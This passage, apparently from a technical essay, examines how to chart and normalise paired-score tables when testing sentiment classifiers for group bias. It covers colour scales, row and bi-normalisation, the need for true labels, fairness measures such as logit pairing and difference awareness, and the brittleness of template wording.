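The results fit a ranking from experiments by Cleveland and McGill in the 1980s. Position on a common axis ranked first, then position on separate axes, length, angle, area and finally colour (*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, 2026). A later online replication largely confirmed this order. But McColeman, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, 2021) knew of no measurements of how accurately people judge ratios from lightness, and attributed its low rank to expert judgement. The new experiment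 is useful partly because it measured both lightness and saturation.

McColeman and colleagues tested something closer to glancing at a heatmap. Their 49 students saw two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, as bars, lines, grey squares or other marks, and then redrew them from memory. The old ranking did not hold, even for two values. The number of values mattered far more than the type of mark, and students did worse with eight values than with four for every type. McColeman and colleagues also cite studies in which people judged averages at least as well from colour as from position.

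Colour suits judging whether the lower triangle of a contingency table is darker overall, because that is like judging an average. But to decide whether one panel has more discordant pairs than its neighbour, a reader has to remember up to 20 cells while looking at another 20.

### The case for separate scales

Giving each panel its own colour scale makes the pattern of errors visible even in a model that makes few. The model above has 5, 10 and 20 pairs in its off-diagonal cells. On a shared scale that runs to 400, those cells would get between 1 and 5 per cent of the full colour and look almost blank. A developer could not tell from the panel what kind of mistake the model still makes.

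Separate colour scales do not distort comparisons within one panel. Every count in the panel has the same divisor, so a cell with twice the colour value has twice the pairs, and the reader can fairly compare the two triangles. Separate scales therefore do not undermine the findings that the single-language Chinese model's errors lie beside the diagonal and that many of one German model's errors are in the corner.

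Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could also take the amount of bias from their charts of mean gaps and use the grids only for its pattern. That is sensible, but neither kind of figure shows how many pairs are discordant, because opposite gaps cancel in the means and the scales differ from grid to grid.

### One scale for every panel

To make panels comparable, a researcher can divide every count by the total number of pairs in its panel and use one colour scale for all the panels. A cell of 40 pairs in 1,000 becomes 4 per cent. If the shared scale runs to 40 per cent, a 4 per cent cell gets a tenth of the full colour in any panel, whatever the panel's largest cell is. Mirror-image cells have the same divisor, so the two triangles also remain comparable.

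Comparing test sets of different sizes requires both dividing the counts by the total and using the same colour scale for every panel. If the researcher divides by the total but scales each panel to its own maximum, the colours don't change, because every cell and the maximum shrink by the same factor. If the panels share a scale but show raw counts, the larger test set looks darker. The German race test is 2.6 times the size of the Japanese one, so 40 pairs would be a much smaller share of it. Panels for models tested on the same sentences need only the shared scale.

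Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019) include the same division in *ConfusionFlow*, a tool for comparing classifiers, so that users can compare results from datasets of different sizes.

Experimental research on shaded maps supports the use of shared scales. *Evaluation of methods for classifying epidemiological data on choropleth maps in series* (2002) describes an experiment in which 56 people answered questions about nine series of maps of American death rates. Using the same legend throughout a series made people about 28 per cent more accurate at comparing maps. Maps differ from contingency tables, but comparing colours across panels is much the same task in both.

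When colour is proportional to the count, one very large cell makes all the others pale. ConfusionFlow also offers a logarithmic scale, which strengthens the colour of small counts. This makes rare errors easier to see but makes imbalances look smaller. Suppose the largest cell has 400 pairs and two mirror-image cells have 40 and 20. On the proportional scale, the two smaller cells get 10 and 5 per cent of the full colour. If the colour follows the logarithm of the count plus one, they get 62 and 51 per cent, so they look much more alike even though one has twice as many pairs as the other.

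### Dividing by row or column totals

Researchers often divide each count in a confusion matrix by its row total, and the scikit-learn function has an option for this. The diagonal of an ordinary matrix then shows what share of each class the classifier got right. But dividing by row totals in a table of paired scores means that the values above the diagonal are no longer comparable with those below it.

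Suppose 30 pairs drop from neutral to negative when the sentence names the minoritised group, and another 30 rise from negative to neutral. Neither group is at a disadvantage in these cells. But if 300 sentences naming the privileged group score neutral and 100 score negative, dividing by these totals gives 30/300, or 0.10, for the drops and 30/100, or 0.30, for the rises. The upper triangle then looks three times as dark as the lower one, as if the classifier were biased against the privileged group.

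Dividing by the row totals can even make a real bias appear reversed. With 60 drops instead of 30 and the same row totals, the two cells become 0.20 and 0.30. The upper triangle still looks darker, although the minoritised sentence's score drops twice as often as it rises.

The distortion would probably be reversed in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, because most of its emotion words are unpleasant. The rows for low scores are likely to have the largest totals, and each cell in the upper triangle is in a lower-scoring row than its mirror image. Dividing by the row totals would therefore make the upper triangle paler and exaggerate bias against the minoritised group, while dividing by the column totals would tend to understate it.

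Row percentages are still useful for narrower questions, such as how often the minoritised sentence scores negative when its partner scores neutral. A reader can use them to compare cells along a row, but not across the diagonal.

### Bi-normalisation can erase the bias

In *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) recommend normalising the rows and columns together so that every row and column sums to 1. They call this bi-normalisation. The method divides each row by its total, then each column by its new total, and repeats both steps until the totals stop changing. Statisticians know it as iterative proportional fitting, which Deming and Stephan proposed for contingency tables in 1940.

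Suppose a classifier has only two classes, negative and positive, and a researcher tests it on 100 pairs. It scores both sentences as negative in 40 pairs and both as positive in 20. It scores only the minoritised sentence as negative in 30 pairs, and only the privileged one in 10. If the pairs are independent, the sign test gives a *z* of 3.2, which is clear evidence of bias against the minoritised group.

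| Step | Both negative | Only privileged negative | Only minoritised negative | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Divide by row totals | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Divide by column totals | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Repeat both steps | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The final table is symmetric, so it no longer shows the bias. This always happens with two classes. The first row contains "both negative" and "only privileged negative", and the first column contains "both negative" and "only minoritised negative". The row and the column must each add up to 1, and they share the "both negative" cell, so the two discordant cells must be equal, however lopsided the original counts were.

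With more classes, some asymmetry can survive bi-normalisation. Erbani and colleagues show that multiplying a row or column by a constant does not change the bi-normalised table. A quasi-symmetric table differs from a symmetric one only by such multiplications, so bi-normalisation makes it symmetric too. The only asymmetry that can remain runs in a loop, as in the earlier cycle example, so the bi-normalised table does not show a general tendency to score one group lower.

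The effect of each method is easy to compare on hypothetical model C, in the version whose shifts all run between neutral and negative:

| Method | Drops, lower triangle | Rises, upper triangle | Drops divided by rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 300 | 180 | 1.67 |
| Divide by grand total | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.67 |
| Divide by row totals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Divide by column totals | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
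| Bi-normalisation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Erbani and colleagues designed the method for tables of true against predicted labels, where removing this difference makes sense. In those tables, unequal row totals may mean only that the test set contains more pictures of one class, and unequal column totals that the classifier predicts one label too often. They call these effects "distribution bias" and want to remove them to show which classes the classifier confuses.

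Erbani and colleagues trained image classifiers on deliberately unbalanced versions of four datasets, then compared the resulting confusion matrices with those from balanced data. Bi-normalised matrices came closest to the balanced ones for every dataset and every degree of imbalance tested.

In a table of paired scores, however, the difference between the row totals and the column totals is the difference between the two groups' scores, so removing it removes the bias that the test was meant to find. Erbani and colleagues treat dark stripes as a distortion to remove, but the Japanese model's dark right-hand column appeared because the model gave too many female sentences the top score.

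People who make maps from satellite images have used the procedure for decades. They compare the map with the true land cover in a confusion matrix. Hardin and Shumway's *Statistical Significance and Normalized Confusion Matrices* (1997) describes the usual practice of normalising such matrices and inspecting them cell by cell.

Rescaling a matrix until every row and column sums to 1 would almost remove the difference between two mirror-image cells in an example from the documentation for GRASS, a free mapping program. The cells start at 12 and 18 and would end at about 0.026 and 0.027. The documentation gives 0.022 and 0.031, but its printed rows add up to 0.992, 1.004 and 1.005, so the calculation stopped before it had finished.

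Empty cells are also a problem, because the procedure is certain to converge only if every count is above zero. GRASS replaces zeros with small fractions, and Erbani and colleagues add a small constant to every cell. A sentiment table may have many empty cells far from the diagonal, so these added values could affect the result.

### Removing the diagonal

In *NEO*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022) surveyed 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple and built Neo, an interactive tool for ordinary confusion matrices. They point out that the diagonal of a good classifier's matrix can hold orders of magnitude more cases than the other cells, so errors become harder to see as the classifier improves. Neo can remove the diagonal and use the full range of colour for the other cells. ConfusionFlow puts the class names on the diagonal instead.

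Removing the diagonal from a table of paired scores makes the types of shift easier to see but hides how common they are. A researcher who removes it should print the share of discordant pairs beside each panel. In the example where the two models have 35 and 350 discordant pairs out of 1,000 each, the shares would be 3.5 and 35 per cent.

Neo also leaves empty cells uncoloured and marks them with a small dash. The same marking on the Japanese panels would have shown whether the model never flipped a score between positive and negative or did so only rarely.

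### Plotting the difference between mirror-image cells

To show direction, a researcher can plot each cell minus its mirror image:

$$d_{ij} = n_{ij} - n_{ji}$$

In the lower triangle, a positive difference means that the minoritised sentence gets the lower of the two scores, and its counterpart the higher, more often than the reverse. The plot could show positive differences in orange, negative ones in blue and zero in white, on a scale that extends equally far on either side of zero. It needs only the ten cells below the diagonal, because the upper triangle repeats them with the opposite sign.

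The colours save the reader from comparing cells on opposite sides of the grid. For the "polarised" classifier from the previous section, whose mean gap is zero, the plot would show an orange cell for the drops from neutral to negative and a blue one for the rises from positive to very positive. The reader can see at once that the direction of the change depends on the starting score.

The plot doesn't show how many shifts cancel out. If all the shifts for models A and C are between neutral and negative, both models have a difference of 120, so their plots would be identical.

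The colouring gives a four-point shift no more colour than a one-point shift. A researcher can correct this by multiplying each difference by the number of points between the two scores. Model A's 120 one-point drops and model B's 30 four-point drops then get the same colour.

### Printing the counts

Each of these plots leaves out something that a reader can recover from the counts. Görtler and colleagues left numbers out of the cells of Neo because long numbers would enlarge the cells and limit how many classes fit on a screen. Some of the practitioners they surveyed work with more than 100 classes, which would mean over 10,000 cells. Users point at a cell to see its count.

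Researchers could print the counts inside the coloured squares. A five-class sentiment table has only 25 cells, and no count in the 2023 studies could have more than four digits, so the numbers would fit easily. All 52 published tables would need 1,300 numbers in total. Researchers could then keep a separate colour scale for each panel to show its pattern, and readers could compare the amounts and run the tests themselves.

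## What cannot be known without the true sentiment

Even with a count in every cell, a table of paired scores does not show what score each sentence should get. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge this in the caption to the grids in their second study, which lists the "actual (ground-truth) sentiment scores" as missing. A reader can see that a classifier scored two sentences differently, but not which score was wrong.

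### The same gap from different mistakes

Suppose a classifier scores the privileged sentence 4 and the minoritised sentence 3. The scores differ by 1, but which one is wrong, or whether both are, depends on the true score.

| True score | Error, privileged sentence | Error, minoritised sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 too low | 2 too low | both underrated, the minoritised one more |
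| 4 | none | 1 too low | penalty for the minoritised group |
| 3 | 1 too high | none | unearned favour to the privileged group |
| 2 | 2 too high | 1 too high | both overrated, the privileged one more |

If the true sentiment is 4, a developer should find out why the minoritised word lowers the score, but if it is 3, the classifier scored the minoritised sentence correctly.

The gap is the same in every row because the true score cancels out. With *p* and *m* for the two predicted scores and *t* for the true score that both sentences share,

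$$p-m=(p-t)-(m-t)$$

The mean gap is therefore the difference between the two groups' average errors, and nobody can recover either average from it.

The table does set an upper limit on accuracy. The two scores in a discordant pair can't both be right, so each such pair contains at least one mistake. Hypothetical model C had 480 discordant pairs in 1,000, so it got at least 480 of its 2,000 sentences wrong and its accuracy is at most 76 per cent. Model B had 30 discordant pairs, so its accuracy is at most 98.5 per cent. The table sets no lower limit, because both scores in any pair can be wrong.

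### Consistent and wrong

In the English gender test, a classifier that always outputs 3 would put all 1,440 pairs on the diagonal. If we count every sentence with an emotion word as positive or negative, the classifier would be right for only 40 of those pairs, or about 3 per cent.

Real systems whose scores change little when a gender word is swapped can be either accurate or very inaccurate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ranked the 2018 submissions by their accuracy on tweets with known intensity scores. Scores from the top ten or fifteen systems on each task tended to change less with the gender word, and so did scores from some of the worst systems. Scores from systems with medium to low accuracy changed more.

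In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tried several ways to make the scores of toxicity classifiers independent of identity words. These classifiers estimate how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. "Blindness" replaces every identity word with the same marker, so the classifier can't distinguish *gay* from *straight*. "Logit pairing" penalises the classifier during training whenever its outputs differ between a comment and a version with the identity word swapped.

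| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods removed the gap. But at the cut-off of 0.5 that the researchers used elsewhere, the blind classifier labels both harmless sentences toxic, while the other labels neither toxic. Blinding the classifier therefore removed the gap partly by making a correct answer wrong. A table of paired decisions would put this pair on the diagonal for both classifiers, so the true label is needed to see which classifier is right.

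### A separate table for each true score

Two models can also have identical tables with bias in them and still differ in accuracy. Suppose models D and E are tested on the same 1,000 pairs, and both produce the table of model A in the version where 120 minoritised sentences drop from neutral to negative. Splitting the pairs by true score separates the two models:

| True score | Privileged score, minoritised score | Model D | Model E |
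|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | negative, negative | 250 | 250 |
| Negative | neutral, negative | 120 | 0 |
| Negative | neutral, neutral | 0 | 120 |
| Neutral | neutral, negative | 0 | 120 |
| Neutral | neutral, neutral | 230 | 110 |
| Other | both correct | 400 | 400 |

Model D's discordant pairs are all truly negative, so it scored every minoritised sentence correctly and 120 privileged sentences too favourably. Model E's discordant pairs are all truly neutral, so it scored 120 minoritised sentences too negatively. It also scored both sentences as neutral in 120 truly negative pairs, and these errors lie on the diagonal of the original table.

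| | Model D, privileged | Model D, minoritised | Model E, privileged | Model E, minoritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Negative sentences scored neutral | 32% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Neutral sentences scored negative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52% |

The mean gap is 0.12 for both models. If a manager follows up every review scored as negative, they will miss some complaints about privileged employees when using model D, and will follow up neutral reviews of minoritised employees when using model E.

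With five classes, the full version needs five grids, or 125 cells. Many would be nearly empty in a test with 1,440 pairs, so a researcher may have to merge some classes.

### Fairness measures that use labels

The lower two rows of the last table are error rates, which many fairness measures compare between groups. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures that met their criteria. They grouped 22 of these into three general forms. A pairwise measure compares groups with each other, a background measure compares each group with a reference such as the whole test set, and a multi-group measure compares all groups at once.

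Each form has a group version and a counterfactual version. Group measures compare results over all the sentences that mention each group, for example by subtracting one group's error rate from another's. Counterfactual measures compare versions of the same sentence and then average the results. The score difference that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used and the mean gap are both pairwise counterfactual measures.

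Under Czarnowska and colleagues' definitions, 15 of the 16 group measures need the true label, compared with three of the six counterfactual measures. Researchers mostly use group measures to check whether a system works equally well for everyone, and often use counterfactual measures to check only whether its output stays the same.

Czarnowska and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on sentences with known labels. For each attribute, such as religion or disability, they wrote 60 templates, with 20 each for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. One classifier, which sorted sentences into positive and negative, missed positive sentences at a clearly different rate when they mentioned cisgender people, but the rate at which it wrongly called negative sentences positive did not differ. A measure restricted to one true class also showed that the problem was among the positive sentences,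 while the version that pooled all the sentences could not show this.

They also argue that the choice of error rate should depend on the harm each error does. Scoring positive sentences about a group as negative can reinforce a stereotype, so it may matter more than the reverse mistake. A table without true labels can't show which of these mistakes occurred.

Paired scores remain useful even when the true labels are known. If a classifier misreads 50 privileged sentences and the partners of 50 others, the two groups have the same error rate, but 100 pairs are discordant. Garg and colleagues point out that error rates can also differ when no pairs are discordant. Suppose reviews of male staff mostly concern repairs and reviews of female staff mostly concern sales. A classifier that ignores gender but understands only repairs would pass every swap test but make more errors on the reviews of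 women.

In one experiment, a toxicity classifier scored swapped comments more alike after logit pairing, but became less equal across identity groups at catching toxic comments. The strongest version of logit pairing cut the average gap between swapped harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002. The gap between identity groups in the share of harmless comments that the classifier passed also fell, from 0.084 to 0.041, but the gap in the share of toxic comments that it caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

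### The case for testing without labels

Defenders of the 2023 method can reply that it tests only for invariance. If two sentences deserve the same score, a difference between their predicted scores is a mistake, whatever the correct score is. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues state that they designed all their test sentences to meet this condition. The argument is sound, and testing this way is much easier, especially in languages with few labelled texts. It also avoids disputes about whether *irritating* deserves a 1 or a 2.

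For some uses, the paired scores are enough to measure the harm. Suppose a company ranks its employees by the average sentiment of their reviews and promotes the top tenth. Inflating the privileged group's scores then harms the others as much as lowering theirs would, because only relative scores count. Models D and E therefore do the same damage, and the mean gap measures it.

Invariance is not enough when the company acts on a fixed cut-off. Scoring one employee's reviews too favourably does not trigger a follow-up for another employee, so it matters whether the model behaves like D or like E. Invariance is also not a reason to adopt a classifier, since a classifier that ignores the text will pass an invariance test.

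### When the group word should change the answer

The reply also assumes that both sentences have the same true score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues name hate speech as the exception. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals and compare *That's so gay* with *That's so straight*. People often use *gay* as an insult on internet forums, so the first sentence is arguably more toxic, and a classifier that scores the two equally is wrong.

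The ordinary classifier and the strongest logit-pairing version gave different answers for some toxic comments containing identity words. In 83 cases only the ordinary classifier was right, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. In 20 cases only the logit-pairing version was right, and none of these was asymmetric. Training for invariance had thus removed some distinctions that the classifier needed.

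Garg and colleagues analysed harmless comments separately to avoid penalising correct distinctions, reasoning that asymmetric pairs are rarer among them. They therefore used the true labels to decide where it was reasonable to require invariance. They also expect asymmetric pairs in sentiment analysis, but not divided so neatly by label.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mention a possible example of paired sentences whose true sentiment differs. The Japanese word *gaijin* means roughly the same as *foreigner* but has more negative sentiment. A reviewer who writes *that gaijin* instead of *that person* may be expressing contempt, and a lower score could then be correct. Equal scores are easier to defend for most of the German and Japanese identity words in the test, which are plain names of nationalities and minorities.

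In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against equal treatment as a general rule. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require telling groups apart. One asks which item an American clothing store that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because the law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

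Wang and colleagues' "difference awareness" measure is the share of correct answers on the half of the questions where the correct answer is that the groups differ. A model that always answered that the groups are the same would score zero on this measure, but would get every question in the other half right. Wang and colleagues concede that some of their correct answers depend on disputable value judgments, such as which insults do more harm.

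*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may do poorly on such questions because they recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment, which is simpler. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. The paper concerns questions of law and harm, not reviews, and gives no reason to reject invariance for a sentence about an irritating conversation.

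### What the emotion words settle

The templates roughly indicate the true sentiment of each sentence. Of the 1,440 English gender pairs, 1,050 have a word for anger, fear or sadness, 350 have a word for joy, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe the remaining 40 as neutral. Most sentences are therefore clearly positive or negative, though those with *serious*, which the corpus lists under sadness, may not be negative.

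The corpus assigns no number to words such as *annoyed* and *furious*, so the emotion word does not determine a sentence's score on a five-point scale. The score also depends on the template. *My daughter feels devastated* describes a painful emotion without criticising anybody, and a scale built from product ratings has no obvious grade for it.

Even knowing only whether the true sentiment is positive or negative would help identify the wrong score when the shift is large. In the earlier ten-pair example, the *funny* pair scored 4 with *him* and 1 with *her*. *Funny* is a joy word in the corpus, so the score for *her* is the mistake. For the *irritating*, *grim* and *great* pairs, it would still be unclear which score is closer to the truth, because both scores in each pair are on the correct side of neutral.

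Knowing the true sentiment could change the reading of the 2023 results. The Japanese word-count classifier often scored the unmarked sentence neutral and the minority sentence very negative. Nearly three quarters of the English pairs contain an unpleasant emotion word, and the Japanese test uses the same four emotions. In many of those Japanese pairs, the very negative score may therefore have been closer to the truth, and the classifier may have failed to detect the unpleasant emotion in the unmarked sentence. The classifier would still be biased, but it would need a different correction. The same applies to the German flips from very positive to very negative, since very positive is wrong for *The conversation with him was horrible*.

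Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues nevertheless write that one German model "inaccurately predicts maximally negative sentiment" for minorities. The grid can't show that these predictions are inaccurate, because the most negative score may be right for the harshest words. Their preference for the "more reasonable" errors of the single-language Chinese model has better support. If a pair's scores are 1 and 5, at least one of them is wrong by two points or more, whatever the true sentiment is. If the scores differ by one point, at least one is wrong, but possibly by only one point. Either model could still make large errors on the pairs on the diagonal, where the two scores match.

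Collecting exact labels would take little work. The 8,640 English sentences come from only 144 combinations of template and emotion word, counting the four neutral templates once each. Raters could score each combination with *this person* in the slot, so that their prejudices about a group would not affect the label. Five raters would make 720 judgements in all. Where they split between 1 and 2, a researcher could accept either score as correct.

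### Accuracy on product reviews

The accuracy scores in the 2023 studies don't show how accurate the classifiers are on the test sentences, because they were measured on Amazon reviews. The reviews are about 200 words long and give a customer's opinion of a product, while the test sentences have around ten words or fewer and mostly describe someone's feelings. A classifier may have learned that *broken* and *refund* predict one star without learning much about *gloomy*.

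The mix of classes also differs. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 per cent of positive texts and 50 per cent of negative ones. It is right 65 per cent of the time when the two are equally common, but 57.5 per cent of the time when three in four texts are negative, as they are among the test sentences with emotion words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that separate training runs of the same model did about equally well on reviews but differed substantially in their bias on the test sentences. A model's results on reviews therefore did not determine how it would treat the test sentences. Taking a majority vote reduced the variation but did not show whether the combined scores were right.

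### An audit with the labels written in

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a much larger study, builds a label into every test sentence. It swaps the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about 12,300 sentences. The sentences cover twelve tasks, four for each type of name. Each set of four includes sentiment, and the other tasks include the credibility of countries and the financial risk of companies.

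The language model GPT-5.1 wrote each sentence from a label and five keywords. Its instructions were to imply the label without stating it, to call the subject X and to leave out identifiable places and events. In one sentence, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The correct label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Each task has about 1,000 sentences, divided evenly among its labels.

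Elbouanani and colleagues ran these sentences through 16 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, in English, Russian and Chinese. They used four kinds of prompt, with or without worked examples and with labels in words or numbers. They tested 9.9 million pairings of name and sentence under all 192 combinations of model, language and prompt, which produced 1.9 billion results. The models are open and were released between December 2023 and April 2025. Testing GPT or Gemini on this scale would have cost too much, so the findings don't cover today's leading systems.

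The bias score starts from the probability that a model gives each label. For sentiment, positive counts as 3, neutral as 2 and negative as 1. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.9. This can register a shift too small to change the chosen label. The researchers then standardise the result within each sentence:

$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *s* is the result for one name, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation for all names of that type in the same sentence. A positive *δ* means the name's result was better than average. The final score averages *δ* over sentences, then over tasks.

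Standardising the scores makes sentences comparable but removes the raw size of the differences between names. If three names score 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 in one sentence and 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 in another, their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both. The differences in the first sentence might never change a label, while those in the second could change many.

| Names compared | Higher average | Lower average |
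|---|---|---|
| Politicians, by alignment | centre to left, 0.040 | right and far right, −0.052 |
| Politicians, by gender | women, 0.075 | men, −0.019 |
| Countries | Western, 0.277 | Global South, −0.053 |
| Companies, by region | Western, 0.045 | Global South, −0.023 |
| Companies, by sector | retail, 0.054 | pharmaceuticals, property and defence, −0.044 |

The most extreme values included −0.87 for Donald Trump, 0.55 for Jacinda Ardern, −1.26 for North Korea and 0.62 for Sweden. For some names, the sign changed with the task. Israel, for example, averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when models judged breaches of international law.

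The general pattern was the same in all three languages, though English prompts produced scores more than twice as far from zero. The preference for Western names remained with Chinese and Russian prompts. Larger models were somewhat more biased than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions were less biased than their base versions. The size of that last difference is uncertain because the paper reports the same two averages, 0.346 and 0.432, for both that comparison and a different one.

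Because the sentences have labels, Elbouanani and colleagues could also calculate an F1 score for each name. Names with a strong bias in either direction tended to have lower F1 scores. North Korea was 0.10 below the average for countries, and 0.16 below on credibility. Alexei Navalny, whom the models favoured, was 0.03 below the average for politicians. No name was more than 0.009 above average. A lower score for a favoured name makes sense when the labels are balanced, because the model will also rate that name too positively in the sentences written as bad news. The 2023 grids could not have shown this loss of accuracy for favoured names.

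The result is a correlation, and most names had F1 scores close to the average. Anonymising the text by replacing every name with X did not significantly change the models' overall performance.

Unlike the 2023 tables, the audit lets anyone check a prediction against the intended label. It also uses thousands of sentences instead of a handful of templates. But the formula for *δ* doesn't include the label, so the bias score alone can't distinguish an unearned favour from a penalty. F1 can't either, because it combines mistakes on all the labels.

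The accuracy of the labels also depends on the sentences that GPT-5.1 wrote. One describes a politician who spends an afternoon listening to residents and proposing solutions, which could count as either "excellent" or "good" leadership. Average F1 was 0.87 for credibility, which has two labels, and 0.38 for regulatory violations, which has six. Tasks with more labels are harder anyway, but some of the mistakes may be reasonable disagreements about degree, like the choice between 1 and 2 for *irritating*.

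To check that invented sentences give realistic results, the researchers compared them with news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. The correlations between the two sets of bias scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above 0.8. Some of the real texts were not entirely human writing, because GPT-5.1 had rewritten them where they contained clues to the original name. A high correlation means that the names come out in a similar order in both sets, but the labels could still be wrong.

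Elbouanani and colleagues add that some differences may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. They instructed GPT-5.1 to write sentences whose labels can be determined from the text alone, but a reader who knows a government's record might reasonably doubt its promises more.

The released data should make it possible to build the missing tables. For credibility, a researcher could make one two-by-two grid for the sentences written as credible and another for the rest, with Sweden in the rows and North Korea in the columns. The cell where only North Korea is "not credible" would count penalties against North Korea in the first grid and favours to Sweden in the second.

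## Whether the pattern comes from the group, the sentences or chance

True labels show which score in a discordant pair is wrong, but not why the two scores differ. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the group word must have caused the difference in that pair. But the same word might have no effect in a paraphrase, and another word for the same group might have a different effect. A second classifier trained the same way might give both sentences the same score.

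### Rewording the templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the wording matters. They wrote 40 variants of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, keeping much the same meaning. For example, *The situation makes her feel angry* became *She is feeling angry due to the situation*. They scored the sentences with a classifier based on RoBERTa and ran a paired t-test on each wording to see whether the male or the female sentences scored as more positive.

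| Result with the original wording | Variants | Male more positive | Female more positive | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male more positive (six templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (one template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 variants gave a different result from the original. Two templates gave the same result in all their variants, while the difference for the template about a conversation was no longer significant in three of its six variants.

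For sentiment, the direction was fairly stable, with 28 variants favouring the male sentences and only one favouring the female ones, so "unreliable" is too strong. Most of the changes were between a significant and a non-significant result. A small change in the average can cause this, but the paper does not report the averages for this task.

The paper's largest figure, a 162 per cent increase in bias, is also misleading. Seshadri and colleagues measured the share of negative traits that a language model links more strongly with male words than with female ones. The share rose from 21 per cent with the original template, *X is [trait]*, to an average of 55 per cent with the variants. An even split would be 50 per cent, so the average moved closer to neutral. The range, from 3 per cent with *can be described as* to 71 per cent with *was*, is better evidence of brittleness.

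The sentiment test used probabilities, but wording matters even more on a five-point scale because scores are rounded. Suppose a classifier calculates a decimal score and rounds it to the nearest class, and *her* always lowers the decimal by 0.1. If a template's sentences score 2.55 with *him*, they score 2.45 with *her*, and the rating drops from neutral to negative in all 200 pairs. A paraphrase that raises every decimal by 0.2 gives 2.75 and 2.65, which both round to neutral. The pronoun has the same effect on the decimal in both wordings, but the table has 200 discordant pairs for the first and none for the second.

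Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise anyone who extends their work to test several paraphrases of each template. A researcher can then make a table for each wording. If most tables are skewed in the same direction, that direction does not depend on one phrase. Resampling the templates cannot replace this check because it only reuses the wordings already in the test.

### Sentences written by language models

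Kardkovács and colleagues use language models to write more varied tests. The user names a type of bias and the groups, and the model lists stereotypes, writes sentences about them and swaps the group. It then rewrites the sentences with different vocabulary or grammar. In one example, a sentence about a man or woman who *immersed himself/herself in coding* got the same result for both, but a version that began *Immersed in coding, he/she* got different results.

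The team tested 14 popular sentiment models. For the average model, about 51 of the roughly 3,600 vocabulary rewrites and 8 of the roughly 900 grammar rewrites revealed a difference that the original sentences had not, about 1 per cent of each. The paper does not give the number of rewrites that removed a difference, so it shows that testing more sentences reveals more failures, but not how often a paraphrase changes the result. Many of the vocabulary rewrites are also not paraphrases, because the instructions ask for half of them to reverse the sentiment.

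The new sentences exposed a difference somewhat more often than the 2018 corpus did. For gender, the average rate was 5.8 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for the corpus. For race, it was 11.2 per cent against 7.2 per cent, but that comparison is less fair because the new race test covers five groups and counts a failure if any two get different results. Each sentence therefore has ten chances to fail, compared with one in the 2018 corpus, which covers only two groups.

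Varied sentences also bring new problems. The language model sometimes changed more than the group, as when it gave a Christian athlete a basketball tournament and a Jewish athlete the Maccabiah Games. Two of the researchers removed 635 test cases by hand. Before the rewriting step, 78 to 93 per cent of the sentences were positive, whereas most emotion words in the 2018 corpus are unpleasant. Positive sentences leave more room for a classifier to lower a minority's scores, so the same classifier could put more pairs in the lower triangle on the new test.

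Results also depend strongly on the sentence in a task that doesn't measure sentiment. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave language models sentences with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted best. They collected 300,000 answers across 30 sentences. The models generally preferred female names and names from the 1980s, but the strength of this preference was "highly sentence-dependent". For instance, the models chose female names more often than average in a sentence about a fight with a spouse.

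Some of this dependence is reasonable. One sentence mentions a 45th birthday, so a name that was popular in the 1980s is a better guess than one from the 2010s. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that the sentence amplifies existing preferences rather than determining them. The order of the names had the largest effect, with the models 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first. A sentiment test avoids this problem if the two sentences are scored separately, but not if a language model is given both and has to choose the more negative one.

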